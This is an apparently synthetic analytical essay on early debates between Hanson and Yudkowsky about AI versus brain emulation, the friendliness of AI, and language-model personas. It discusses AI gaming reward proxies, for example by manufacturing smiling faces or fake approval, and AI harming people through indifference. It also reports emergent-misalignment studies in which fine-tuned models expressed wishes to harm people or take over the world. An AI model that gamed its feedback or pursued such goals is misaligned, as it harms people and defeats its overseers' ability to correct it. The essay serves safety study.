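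At that point a port becomes attractive, since it needs no theory of how a brain thinks. Hanson thought this order of events "rather likely", but he presented it conditionally, under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard". Much of his later work on emulations doesn't address the order. In his main 2008 post on them he assumed a world without other machine intelligence and left the odds to other posts, and in the 2012 talk he set aside feasibility and timing to describe the economy emulations would create.

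His evidence that AI is hard came from the record of the field, in which he had worked for nine years at Lockheed and NASA. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on a society of emulations, he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace the remaining work would take two to four centuries, long enough for emulation to arrive first. The poll was informal and the projection assumes that progress does not speed up, but the researchers were judging work they knew at first hand.

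In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about why AI progress had been slow. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important design choices, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge inside it. He thought researchers kept rearranging a few old architectures while their systems lacked content. He therefore admired Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. He wrote that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy", because nobody could build a living cell or a developed economy that way either.

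He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would together improve it by a factor of 2^20, about a million, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough. He was arguing against the idea that one small team could suddenly race ahead of everyone else, but the calculation also bears on whether AI or brain emulation comes first. If AI needs a long run of rare insights, somebody may well finish brain emulation first.

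### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky mainly replied that people mistake their own ignorance for a fact about intelligence. A thing looks impenetrable to someone who doesn't know how it works. Chemistry must have looked that way to alchemists, who memorised what could be done with acids and found gold hard to make, but the work became much easier once chemists reached the right insights. AI's slow progress might therefore show only that its researchers lacked the insight they needed.

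Hanson answered that some systems are a mass of details that people have to master one by one, and that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often such insights have come in the past. Yudkowsky said this conflated whether compact insights about intelligence exist with whether anyone is likely to find them soon. He was right to separate the two questions, but whether AI or emulation comes first depends on the second, and on that Hanson could at least cite the record of past insights.

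A more specific objection challenged the claim that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it. Hanson expected the first emulations to be too expensive, and costs then to fall by several orders of magnitude as engineers found details they could leave out. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could make a brain model a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would already understand enough to write an AI. Hanson replied that he was counting from a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap supported this view. His reply is fair if the unneeded detail is in the models of single cells, but savings that require changes to how brain regions work together would need the understanding that emulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

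Yudkowsky accepted that emulation was possible. In a 2008 post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. They could run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain, wait for the internet to become intelligent, type in common sense as Cyc's staff did, duplicate a brain part by part, or evolve an intelligence by simulated natural selection. He said the last two would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say that the neural networks would work.

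When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted the essay for discussion, the only reader to comment objected that people can build things they don't understand. Machine learning, the reader wrote, routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. This comment describes how AI later developed better than anything in the original debate.

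### What forecasters expected

Shulman took a middle position in his LessWrong comments of 2010. AI and emulation draw on inputs that overlap only partly, so each needs its own spread of likely dates. He thought AI's date was the more uncertain, and so gave substantial probability to its coming before emulation and to its coming after. A technology whose date is uncertain keeps a good chance of arriving early even if its average date is late. For example, someone who felt sure that emulation would arrive in 2060, and thought AI equally likely to arrive in any decade from the 2020s to the 2110s, should give AI a 40 per cent chance of coming first.

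Surveys showed that mainstream AI researchers and the smaller group who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence disagreed sharply about whole-brain emulation. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked both groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and allowed more than one answer. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 per cent of the conference respondents chose whole-brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did. The two groups otherwise gave very similar answers.

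None of the most-cited authors chose emulation. This is striking but limited evidence, because the question was about contributions, not about what would arrive first. One respondent could choose emulation because scanned brains would teach AI researchers something, and another could leave it out because it belongs to neuroscience and seemed irrelevant. These authors were also experts on AI, with no special knowledge of the microscopy that emulation requires. Still, if AI researchers had seen emulation as a serious competitor, at least one of them would probably have chosen it.

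Writers often quote 2064 as the median date for the arrival of whole-brain emulation. Some credit the date to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and others to a statistical model that Sandberg built later. The later model is much more likely to be the source. The roadmap lists when the computing needed for each level of detail would become affordable, which doesn't give a median arrival date. A simulation model gives one by drawing the uncertain quantities at random many times and recording when emulation arrives in each run.

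Any such date also assumes that emulation is possible. The physicist Richard Jones thinks it is infeasible because it would require simulating the brain's molecules, and a forecaster who gives him even a small chance of being right has to allow for the possibility that emulation never arrives. Bostrom thought the necessary technologies could be developed by very roughly the middle of the century. Respondents to his survey with Müller gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. On these figures, AI was more likely to arrive first, but the gap between the two dates was much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

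### The race in late 2026

As of October 2026, AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, which converse, write working programs and solve difficult problems in mathematics. Researchers have not yet finished emulating a worm.

Whether human-level AI has already arrived before brain emulation depends on what counts as human-level. Current models do better than most people on many written tasks, but their abilities are uneven. A model may outscore graduates in an exam and still need a person to notice that its experiment answers the wrong question. People who give more weight to exam results than to such mistakes say that human-level AI is here or very close, and others disagree.

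Hanson's 1994 essay contains an economic test for human-level AI that avoids arguments over exam results. He wrote that without human-level AI, human work stays very productive, so an economy that loses much of its labour loses much of its output. With human-level AI, he wrote, each person would have something like a hundred workers as skilled as themselves and hardly any reason to take a job. Employers in 2026 still pay people to do intellectual work, and most firms would stop functioning without them, so by this test human-level AI has not arrived. Hanson also allowed from the start that computers might beat people at many specific tasks before human-level AI arrived, so such victories do not refute him.

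Brain emulation could still come before AI, but there are few ways left for that to happen. AI would have to stop just short of the full range of human work, because of a technical barrier or because governments halted it, and stay there while neuroscientists mapped a human brain and learned to infer what its neurons do. Neuroscientists are not close to doing either. The early writers who expected AI to come first look very likely to have been right.

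It's less clear that they were right for the reasons they gave. Their claim that one workable design is enough has held up well, since most recent progress comes from a single family of methods, large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Their claim that engineers would not copy biology in detail has also held up well, since the makers of language models needed no brain scans.

Yudkowsky's second lesson from history, that engineers reproduce a natural phenomenon only after it has stopped being mysterious, fared worse. The people who train language models understand the training procedure but can explain only a little of how the finished network produces its answers. They specified a network and a measure of error, and training determined what went into the network. They did not pick out the useful parts of human thought and discard the rest, as the comparison with aircraft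 suggested they would.

Gradient descent may need far less computing than evolution, which Yudkowsky thought might require a Moon-sized computer. In the 2014 comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, participants discussed Bostrom's estimate of the computing needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence. The estimate was between 10^10 and 10^20 times what $500 billion would then buy. But one commenter pointed out that evolution doesn't use gradient descent, as researchers do to train neural networks. Natural selection gets roughly one piece of information from each organism, which is whether it breeds. In gradient descent, a computer works out which way a small change to each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error, then changes them all at once. This can reduce the computing needed by a factor as large as the number of adjustable numbers, and the commenter suggested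 that this alone might close ten orders of magnitude of the gap.

This also weakens the contrast between basements and laboratories. The companies that build the strongest models train them in data centres full of specialised processors, which are about as hard to hide as the uploading laboratory imagined in 1999. Yudkowsky was right that AI would not have to wait for the equipment needed for emulation, but home computers were not enough to build it.

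Hanson was also partly right and partly wrong. He was wrong to call it fantasy to feed raw data into a general architecture, because language models begin in roughly that way. In the same exchange, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to find some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". That content mattered as much as he said, but the models acquired it by training on a large share of what people have written, without anyone having to type it in fact by fact.

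Training also turned out to be a third way to get the program, besides Hanson's rewrite and port. It is as if a firm had lost the old code and never understood the job, but had kept billions of pages of the old program's output and adjusted a new program until it could continue any page convincingly. This comes close to what Hanson defended in 2007, which was copying a complex system's outward behaviour without knowing how it works, though he expected people to do it by opening the brain rather than by using text.

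So AI moved ahead of brain emulation without the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky considered necessary, and without the brain scans that Hanson expected to replace that theory. The early writers who bet on AI have been right so far about which would lead, but they expected it to be developed more carefully than it has been. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if a method nobody understands could produce an AI, its builders would have no way to predict that anything good would come of it.

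## Why an AI built for ease would not be friendly by default

Yudkowsky at first held the opposite view, that a future of superhuman minds could not go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, he recalled thinking that such a future, if humanity lived to see it, "would be too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had drawn up his own proposals for building AI in 1997.

By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to give an AI good values deliberately. He later admitted that although he knew they could fail, he had not really believed it. That changed in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done if carried out. He dropped his plan to start writing code and resolved not to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

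Yudkowsky came to see the 2001 book as a mistake too, and in June 2006 he called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". Later that month he could not think of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. One reader of the 2008 post asked how much these large past errors had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. That is a fair question about any design he might propose, but it is a weaker objection to his caution, because someone who has often been wrong about what an AI would do has more reason to check before running one.

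The mature version of his argument is in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in draft and published in 2008. The book and the chapter together rest on four premises:

1. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do.
2. Human values are many, and a mind does not acquire them just by becoming intelligent.
3. A capable system with other goals harms people through indifference, without any hostility.
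4. Whoever builds the first such system has probably put speed ahead of care.

Yudkowsky did not list these arguments separately, but separating them helps because they have different weaknesses. They could also support either a modest or a strong version of the values claim. The modest version is that friendliness is not automatic, so nobody should count on it. The strong version is that an AI built for ease is very unlikely to be friendly. Someone who gives such an AI a 50 per cent chance of being friendly accepts only the modest version.

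### How far minds can differ

The chapter first explains why people are so alike. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour the complete organ. Complex machinery evolves only when nearly everyone already has the earlier parts, so nearly everyone ends up with the same machinery. This is why people everywhere feel joy, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions. AI designers face no such limit, and Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to one another "than you are to a ...".

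People readily accept this but find it hard to apply. He described a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors cover every square centimetre of the Earth. When the readers answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to treat the computer as humanlike, though less than other readers did with God.

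*Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of somebody punching a young AI on the nose. A human would clench his fists before he had time to think. The AI has no such reflex and might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that expecting retaliation deters attackers, and that retaliating would serve its own goals. The human urge to retaliate is a complicated product of evolution, and Yudkowsky thought it extremely unlikely to appear in source code by itself.

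He said the same of selfishness, and in 2001 this made him hopeful. Human motives centre on the self because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. An AI might look after itself only as a means to something else, as a person looks after a useful computer, so its designers would have no selfishness to suppress. He called this one of the only reasons Friendly AI was possible at all. The range of possible minds therefore removes the usual grounds for expecting an AI to have vices such as cruelty and greed, as well as those for expecting it to have virtues.

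One objection is that nobody picks a mind at random from all possible minds. Suppose a million designs would work, and only ten of them would be friendly. A random choice would find a friendly one once in 100,000 tries. But if the methods engineers use can reach only twenty designs, including all ten friendly ones, the chance is one in two, however many other designs would work.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He warned readers not to make claims about all possible minds, and said the task was to choose one system whose good effects somebody could justify. He also observed that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car. Toyota still makes working cars because its engineers try to make them and can tell when they have failed.

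The analogy fails when builders can check an AI's competence more easily than its goals. An AI that can't plan delivery routes will be found out in its first week, but one that plans them well will pass the same tests even if its goal is only loosely connected with what its customers want. In one of the chapter's paths to catastrophe, researchers build an AI they don't understand but believe it will be friendly. So the range of possible minds matters only when nothing in the builders' methods makes a friendly one more likely. The range alone shows that intelligence does not imply human motives, but it does not give the probability that an AI will be friendly.

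### What intelligence does not supply

Yudkowsky calls the common mistake of predicting what an AI will do from what it could do, without considering what it would want, the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake." An example is concluding that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will cure diseases, or wipe out humanity, because it could.

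Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover good values as it discovers facts. Those who follow Kant hold that anyone who reasons well enough will recognise moral duties, while those who follow Hume hold that an agent can use reasoning only to work out how to get what it already wants. Yudkowsky in effect sided with Hume. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI that judged changes to its goals the same way would have no reason to replace a strange goal with a kinder one.

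The existence of clever, callous people suggests that a mind can reason badly about morality while reasoning well about everything else. A follower of Kant may be right that this AI has reasoned badly, but that would be reassuring only if engineers could not build a capable machine with that flaw.

Human values are also hard to state. In an example from *Creating Friendly AI*, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it kills everyone by turning the Solar System into a computer to work on it. People see that this is wrong, although the request did not forbid it, because they share many judgements that they never spell out. Yudkowsky sometimes summarised Friendliness as partly "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he said this summary was meant for other humans, who already understand the words, not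 for an early AI.

He did not think programmers would have to type in every value. He thought building an AI that gets one particular decision right was a smaller problem than building one that can learn what is right, and that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would have to be good at learning anyway. The problem he considered unique to Friendly AI was making the machine want to learn. This makes the complexity of human values less of an obstacle than it first appears, since an AI could study them as it would any complicated subject. But a system can understand what people value without acting on those values, as a con artist does.

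### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought training could supply the motive. In a 2001 article he proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

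Yudkowsky used a machine trained on smiles as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as its makers wrote it but doesn't do what they expected. He retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A machine trained on smiles might likewise count a tiny picture of a smiling face as a smile, and Yudkowsky suggested that, if it were powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

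Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine in the story is intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet cannot tell a drawing from a face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, makes the same point about another imagined AI, which forcibly rewires everyone's brain so that they are happy sitting in bottles of dopamine. It argues that people would think a human who suggested this was insane, so it is odd to call a machine that suggests it superintelligent.

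Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell a drawing from a face, but might not sort them as its makers wanted. Labeled examples alone don't settle how it will sort them. If pictures are made of four squares, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2^6, or 64, of those ways fit every label. These 64 differ only on the other six pictures, so the choice among them must come from the learner. With real photographs, far more ways would fit the labels.

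He also thought correction would come too late. While the AI is weak, it cannot manufacture molecular smiling faces, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as a mistake. By the time it can, it is a superintelligence, and the galaxy of smiling faces it could make would far outweigh its trainers' frowns. He rejected the suggestion that the machine would know better, because the AI "*is* the code" and does not receive it to look over and hand back if it is wrong.

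Hibbard replied that people agree widely about what counts as a human face. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do, and hardly anyone thinks a molecular drawing is a person. He seems to have been right about recognition, since current AI systems easily tell cartoon smiles from photographs of people. But his argument does not show that a system that knows what people mean will pursue it. If engineers wire in a crude detector early on, as he proposed in 2001, the finished machine may understand happiness perfectly and still act to trigger the detector.

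Hibbard had already dropped the fixed detector in a 2004 paper, which he quoted in his first reply to the chapter. In the revised design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the agreement of the people it currently recognised would reinforce it. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might make tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces. The revised design lets people correct the machine after its training begins, which answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint about timing, but it works only while the machine cannot easily manufacture or manipulate their agreement.

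Hibbard also listed conditions that a fair test of his ideas should include. One was that the machine should give dead people the lowest possible happiness score, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. Suppose it averages happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, and three people score 8, 6 and 1. The average is 5. If the machine kills the third person and stops counting him, the average rises to 7, but if it must count him as 0, the average falls to about 4.7. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on a sinking ship, which was unkind, since each condition does prevent a real failure. But Hibbard had to think of each failure before he could rule it out, and this is the practical difficulty with values that people have never fully written down.

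### Harm through indifference

The AIs in these examples could harm people without hating them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic, treats congestion as bad in itself, and might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would be like an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic who ranks traffic above human life. A Friendly controller would reduce congestion because people want to arrive on time, so it would have a reason to stop if its methods did more harm than the delays. His chapter applies the point to a far more powerful AI, which neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

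Indifference to human welfare is harmless when a system is weak or its goals require nothing that people need. A chess program, for example, is indifferent to human welfare but does not harm anyone as a result. Yudkowsky's premise therefore applies to systems that control much of what people depend on.

A simple calculation shows how bad it would be for such a system to leave something out. Suppose it has ten units of resources to divide between a good its makers measure, x, and a good they forgot, y. In the traffic example, x might be speed and y pedestrian safety. How much people lose depends on how the two goods combine. True value might be √(xy) if each good is worthless without the other, or √x + √y if one can partly make up for the other.

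| Units to x and y | √(xy) | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 9 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best under both formulas. A system that maximises x alone puts all ten units into x, which destroys all the value under the first formula but only 29 per cent of it under the second. The claim that one forgotten value can ruin the future therefore depends on the first formula.

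More power makes the difference larger. If the same single-minded system has 1,000 units, the first formula still gives 0, but the second gives 31.6, about seven times the best that anyone could do with ten units. If the second formula is right, people would have reason to be glad to have the machine, even though it ignored half of what they cared about.

The loss also grows with the number of goods left out. With n goods that partly make up for one another, a system that maximises only one achieves 1/√n of the best possible value, which is 71 per cent for two goods and 10 per cent for a hundred. If human values are as numerous as Yudkowsky thought, the loss is serious even under this milder formula, though never total.

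People can trade some of the things they value for others, but not all of them. A city with fewer concerts and more parks might be about as good to live in, but no number of parks makes up for having no air to breathe. The argument is strongest where the makers forget something that everything else depends on, such as people staying alive or keeping some say over what happens to them, and much weaker where they forget a matter of taste. Makers are also less likely to forget basic needs, though the traffic controller example shows how a goal can leave one out because it seemed too obvious to mention.

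### Speed before care

None of this would matter much if builders took care before they built, but Yudkowsky thought better computers would make that less likely, because computing power can replace understanding in building an AI but does not help much with making it friendly. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described the intelligence needed to build an AI as starting far above human ability and falling slowly as computers improved, until the best existing project could reach it. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness did not fall. If the first requirement fell below the second, some people could build an AI without being able to make it friendly.

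In 2001 he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI. A careful team would then finish only slightly later than an equally skilled careless one, and differences in money and talent would affect the race far more.

He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that people could evolve an AI by trial and error. Teaching it values would then become the largest part of the programmers' work, so a project that skipped this would win. He guessed that humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". If, to use an invented figure, each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of skipping the work, the chance that none would skip it is 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

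By 2008 he no longer thought he knew how to do the extra work, so he could hardly keep treating it as a small addition. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand was unlikely to build that AI first. He also thought it risky to work on Friendliness without a concrete AI design, because the theorist would probably miss important things. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

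Both of them may have been right, and this is what makes the race dangerous. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers feared the wrong thing because they could vividly imagine reading about a rival's success in the newspapers, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. But the race could be dangerous even if he was wrong about them, because a builder who fully understands the danger may still hurry if he expects a less careful rival to finish first.

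How much the race favours carelessness depends on how much time care takes and how far apart the competitors are. A project with a five-year lead can spend a year on safety work and stay ahead, whereas one with a month's lead probably can't. The premise also assumes that care is purely a disadvantage, which an economist is likely to question.

### Buyers and rivals

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that people who make new kinds of minds have good reason to avoid making ones that turn against them. A product has to please its buyers, so a company whose robot butler ignores what its owner means will lose sales to a rival whose butler doesn't. The market then rewards at least some of the care that Yudkowsky expected a race to remove.

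Customer demand is the best reason to doubt that AI built for ease would simply be indifferent to people. To serve customers, even builders in a hurry have to get a good deal of human preference into the machine. But buyers can reward only what they notice and care about. A city that buys a traffic controller hears from drivers every day but may learn about the danger to pedestrians only after an accident. Customers also cannot test how a product would behave if it became powerful enough to ignore them.

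Hanson thought that if builders lost control of their machines, the main cause would be that they had overestimated how much control they had. Yudkowsky came close to agreeing in his chapter, where he wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, provided the builders know that they don't know. Hanson and Yudkowsky differed more about how much damage one such misjudgement could do.

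Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that it would soon have almost unlimited power. Hanson expected many systems, with power spread among them. The table of goods shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a system that cares only about x controls eight of the ten units, and people keep the other two. If people put both into y, the result is 4 even under the harsher formula, not far below the best possible 5. If the system controls nine units, the result is 3. Value falls to zero only when the system controls all ten. So if power is spread among many systems, a badly designed AI could be a nuisance, or a disaster for some people, without ending everyone's future.

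That protection lasts only as long as people can keep their share. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined superintelligences appearing one after another, most of them good, until eventually an aggressive one appeared and consumed everyone who lacked impregnable defences. This assumes that one attacker can beat the defenders who came before it, but he admitted in the same passage that, at the limits of technology, the contest between attack and defence "could go either way". Another difficulty for Hanson is that many systems can check one another only if they don't all have the same fault, and companies that copy one another's methods may copy the mistakes too.

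### Not automatic, or very unlikely

Most of these arguments support the modest conclusion. The range of possible minds and the gap between capability and motive show that a machine can be intelligent without being good. The tank story and the 64 ways to sort six unlabelled pictures show that it can pass tests without learning what its makers intended. So a builder who has only watched an AI perform well does not yet know that it is friendly.

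Yudkowsky often went further. In the 2008 post he described telling other researchers how small the target was in the space they were searching, and hearing them ask how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. The comparison assumes that nothing guides an AI's builders towards the target, which is the point in dispute. Lottery tickets almost always lose because the draw is random and there are a great many tickets, but builders do not choose designs at random. Training on human behaviour might guide them to a small target without their understanding how, and so might the wish to please customers.

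The strong conclusion needs more specific support. It would follow if the usual methods reliably produced goals that only looked right during testing, if slightly wrong goals were about as bad as very wrong ones, and if nobody could correct the machine afterwards. The first condition concerns particular methods, and Yudkowsky could not test it because the systems did not yet exist. The harsher formula for combining goods supports the second, but only for values that everything else depends on. A very sudden rise in an AI's power would support the third, and Yudkowsky thought such a rise most likely, while Hanson did not.

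Yudkowsky meant some of his assumptions as safety margins, not forecasts. In 2001 he wrote that an engineer designing a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected number of people will drive over it, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks, while the banker financing it assumes half the expected number. Both are being careful rather than predicting the traffic. Yudkowsky was partly reasoning like the engineer when he assumed that an AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours and that its makers would have to get it right the first time. He also believed several of his cautious assumptions, but they would belong in a safety plan even if he had not.

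The modest conclusion may be enough for deciding whether to switch a machine on. Yudkowsky compared the risk from an AI with power over billions of people to the risk from one that runs traffic for a few million. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the first deserves as much weight as the certainty of the second. He did not accept this arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that the stakes should count as well as the odds. On that view, a builder who thought an untested design had an even chance of being friendly should not run it, and would not need to settle whether the true figure was 50 per cent or one in a million.

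## Whether AI trained on human data is friendly

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about training a machine on smiling faces before any machine could follow a conversation. Large language models now can, so researchers can test some early claims about training and values on working systems.

These models fit most of the description of quick-and-dirty AI. Engineers find them by an automated search over billions of adjustable numbers, and no theory predicts what values the resulting model will have. The companies building these models are racing one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in its January 2026 announcement *Claude's new constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the company's ideals. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training a model's character as essential at leading laboratories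 but not well established in the academic literature.

The description fits badly in two respects. The companies work hard on how their models behave, as Hanson expected of firms with customers to please. The search also starts from an enormous amount of human writing, which the early argument did not account for and which might make the resulting mind more humanlike.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

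Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, its penalty is

penalty = −log(p)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6 if the network gave the right token a 1 per cent chance and 0.7 if the chance was 50 per cent. Gradient descent gradually lowers the penalty over trillions of tokens.

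People wrote most of the text, and much of it is about people, although the formula doesn't mention them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a network that had only been through pre-training. The network was completing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. In its ending, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To assign that ending a high probability, a network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

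At this stage the network has no character of its own. It will continue a swindler's letters as readily as a nurse's diary. Engineers can already make it act as a crude assistant by giving it a transcript of a helpful assistant talking to a user and having it write the next reply. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this with fourteen sample conversations.

The second stage, post-training, makes the assistant the character the network usually plays. The network writes replies to users' requests, and each reply gets a score, which may come from people, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The training then adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely.

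Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. Its constitution describes the values and conduct the company hopes Claude will have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to help produce artificial training text and to help rank a model's possible responses. Most of the document explains principles, but it also contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), another forbids Claude to kill or disempower humanity.

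The document leaves a clear trace in the model. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude’s new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values before Anthropic had published one. The text was not in the conversation's instructions, so the model must have learned it in training, as Anthropic soon confirmed. But a model that can recite its values may still fail to act on them.

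### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, think post-training mostly selects and refines a character the network could already portray. They compare the network to an author with a huge cast of characters. Users read the lines of one character, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. On this view, anyone predicting the effect of a training example should ask what sort of person would give that reply to that request.

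If this is right, engineers are choosing among characters that people have described, rather than from all possible minds, and they can choose a decent one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that Claude will draw on human concepts by default because its training includes human text.

One reason to expect training to work this way is that a network that can already portray thousands of people pursuing their goals needs only a small change to become good at portraying one helpful person. Building a new kind of agent inside it would take a larger change. Marks and colleagues compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, where evolution adapted the same set of bones for different uses instead of growing a new limb each time.

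Studies of the networks' internal activity give some support. Lu and colleagues (2025, described by Marks and colleagues) found a direction in that activity that tracks how much a model is behaving as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The direction also exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

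The most striking evidence comes from experiments in which the character went bad. Betley and colleagues reported the best known of these in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, they took well-behaved models and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them a little further, on the narrow task of writing computer code, using sample answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that was requested for educational purposes.

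Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is bizarre if fine-tuning only teaches a skill, but much less so if the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to the Assistant being honest and competent, 9 per cent to it being careless and 1 per cent to it being malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of programs, a careless one in 20 per cent and a malicious one in 50 per cent. After the model sees an insecure program, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that it would write such a program, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent.

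| Insecure programs seen | Honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 58% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 37% | 63% |

After three examples, malice is the leading explanation, although none of them mentions it. Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to teach a class. All three characters would supply it about equally often, so the example is no evidence of which one the model is playing. The probabilities stay at their starting values, which matches the result with the educational requests. Engineers now use this technique, called inoculation prompting, when they cannot keep bad examples out of the training data.

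*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the bad character inside the network by comparing four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features that people can often interpret. The fine-tuning had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features in the original models made up to 62 per cent of their answers misaligned. Suppressing such features in the fine-tuned models brought their behaviour nearly back to normal.

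Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This does not prove that the stories caused the misconduct, since a model trained without them might have learned about villains from other text. Tice and colleagues (2026, described by Marks and colleagues) tested the effect of training text more directly by adding extra descriptions of AI behavior to the pre-training text of some models. The finished assistants behaved worse when the added text described badly behaved AI and better when it described well-behaved AI.

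The damage is also less uniform than the word "character" implies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found broad misalignment that affected some questions much more than others. The network's activity on a question before the fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This suggests the fine-tuning draws on tendencies already present, which fits the persona account, but a person who turned malicious would probably be more consistent across questions.

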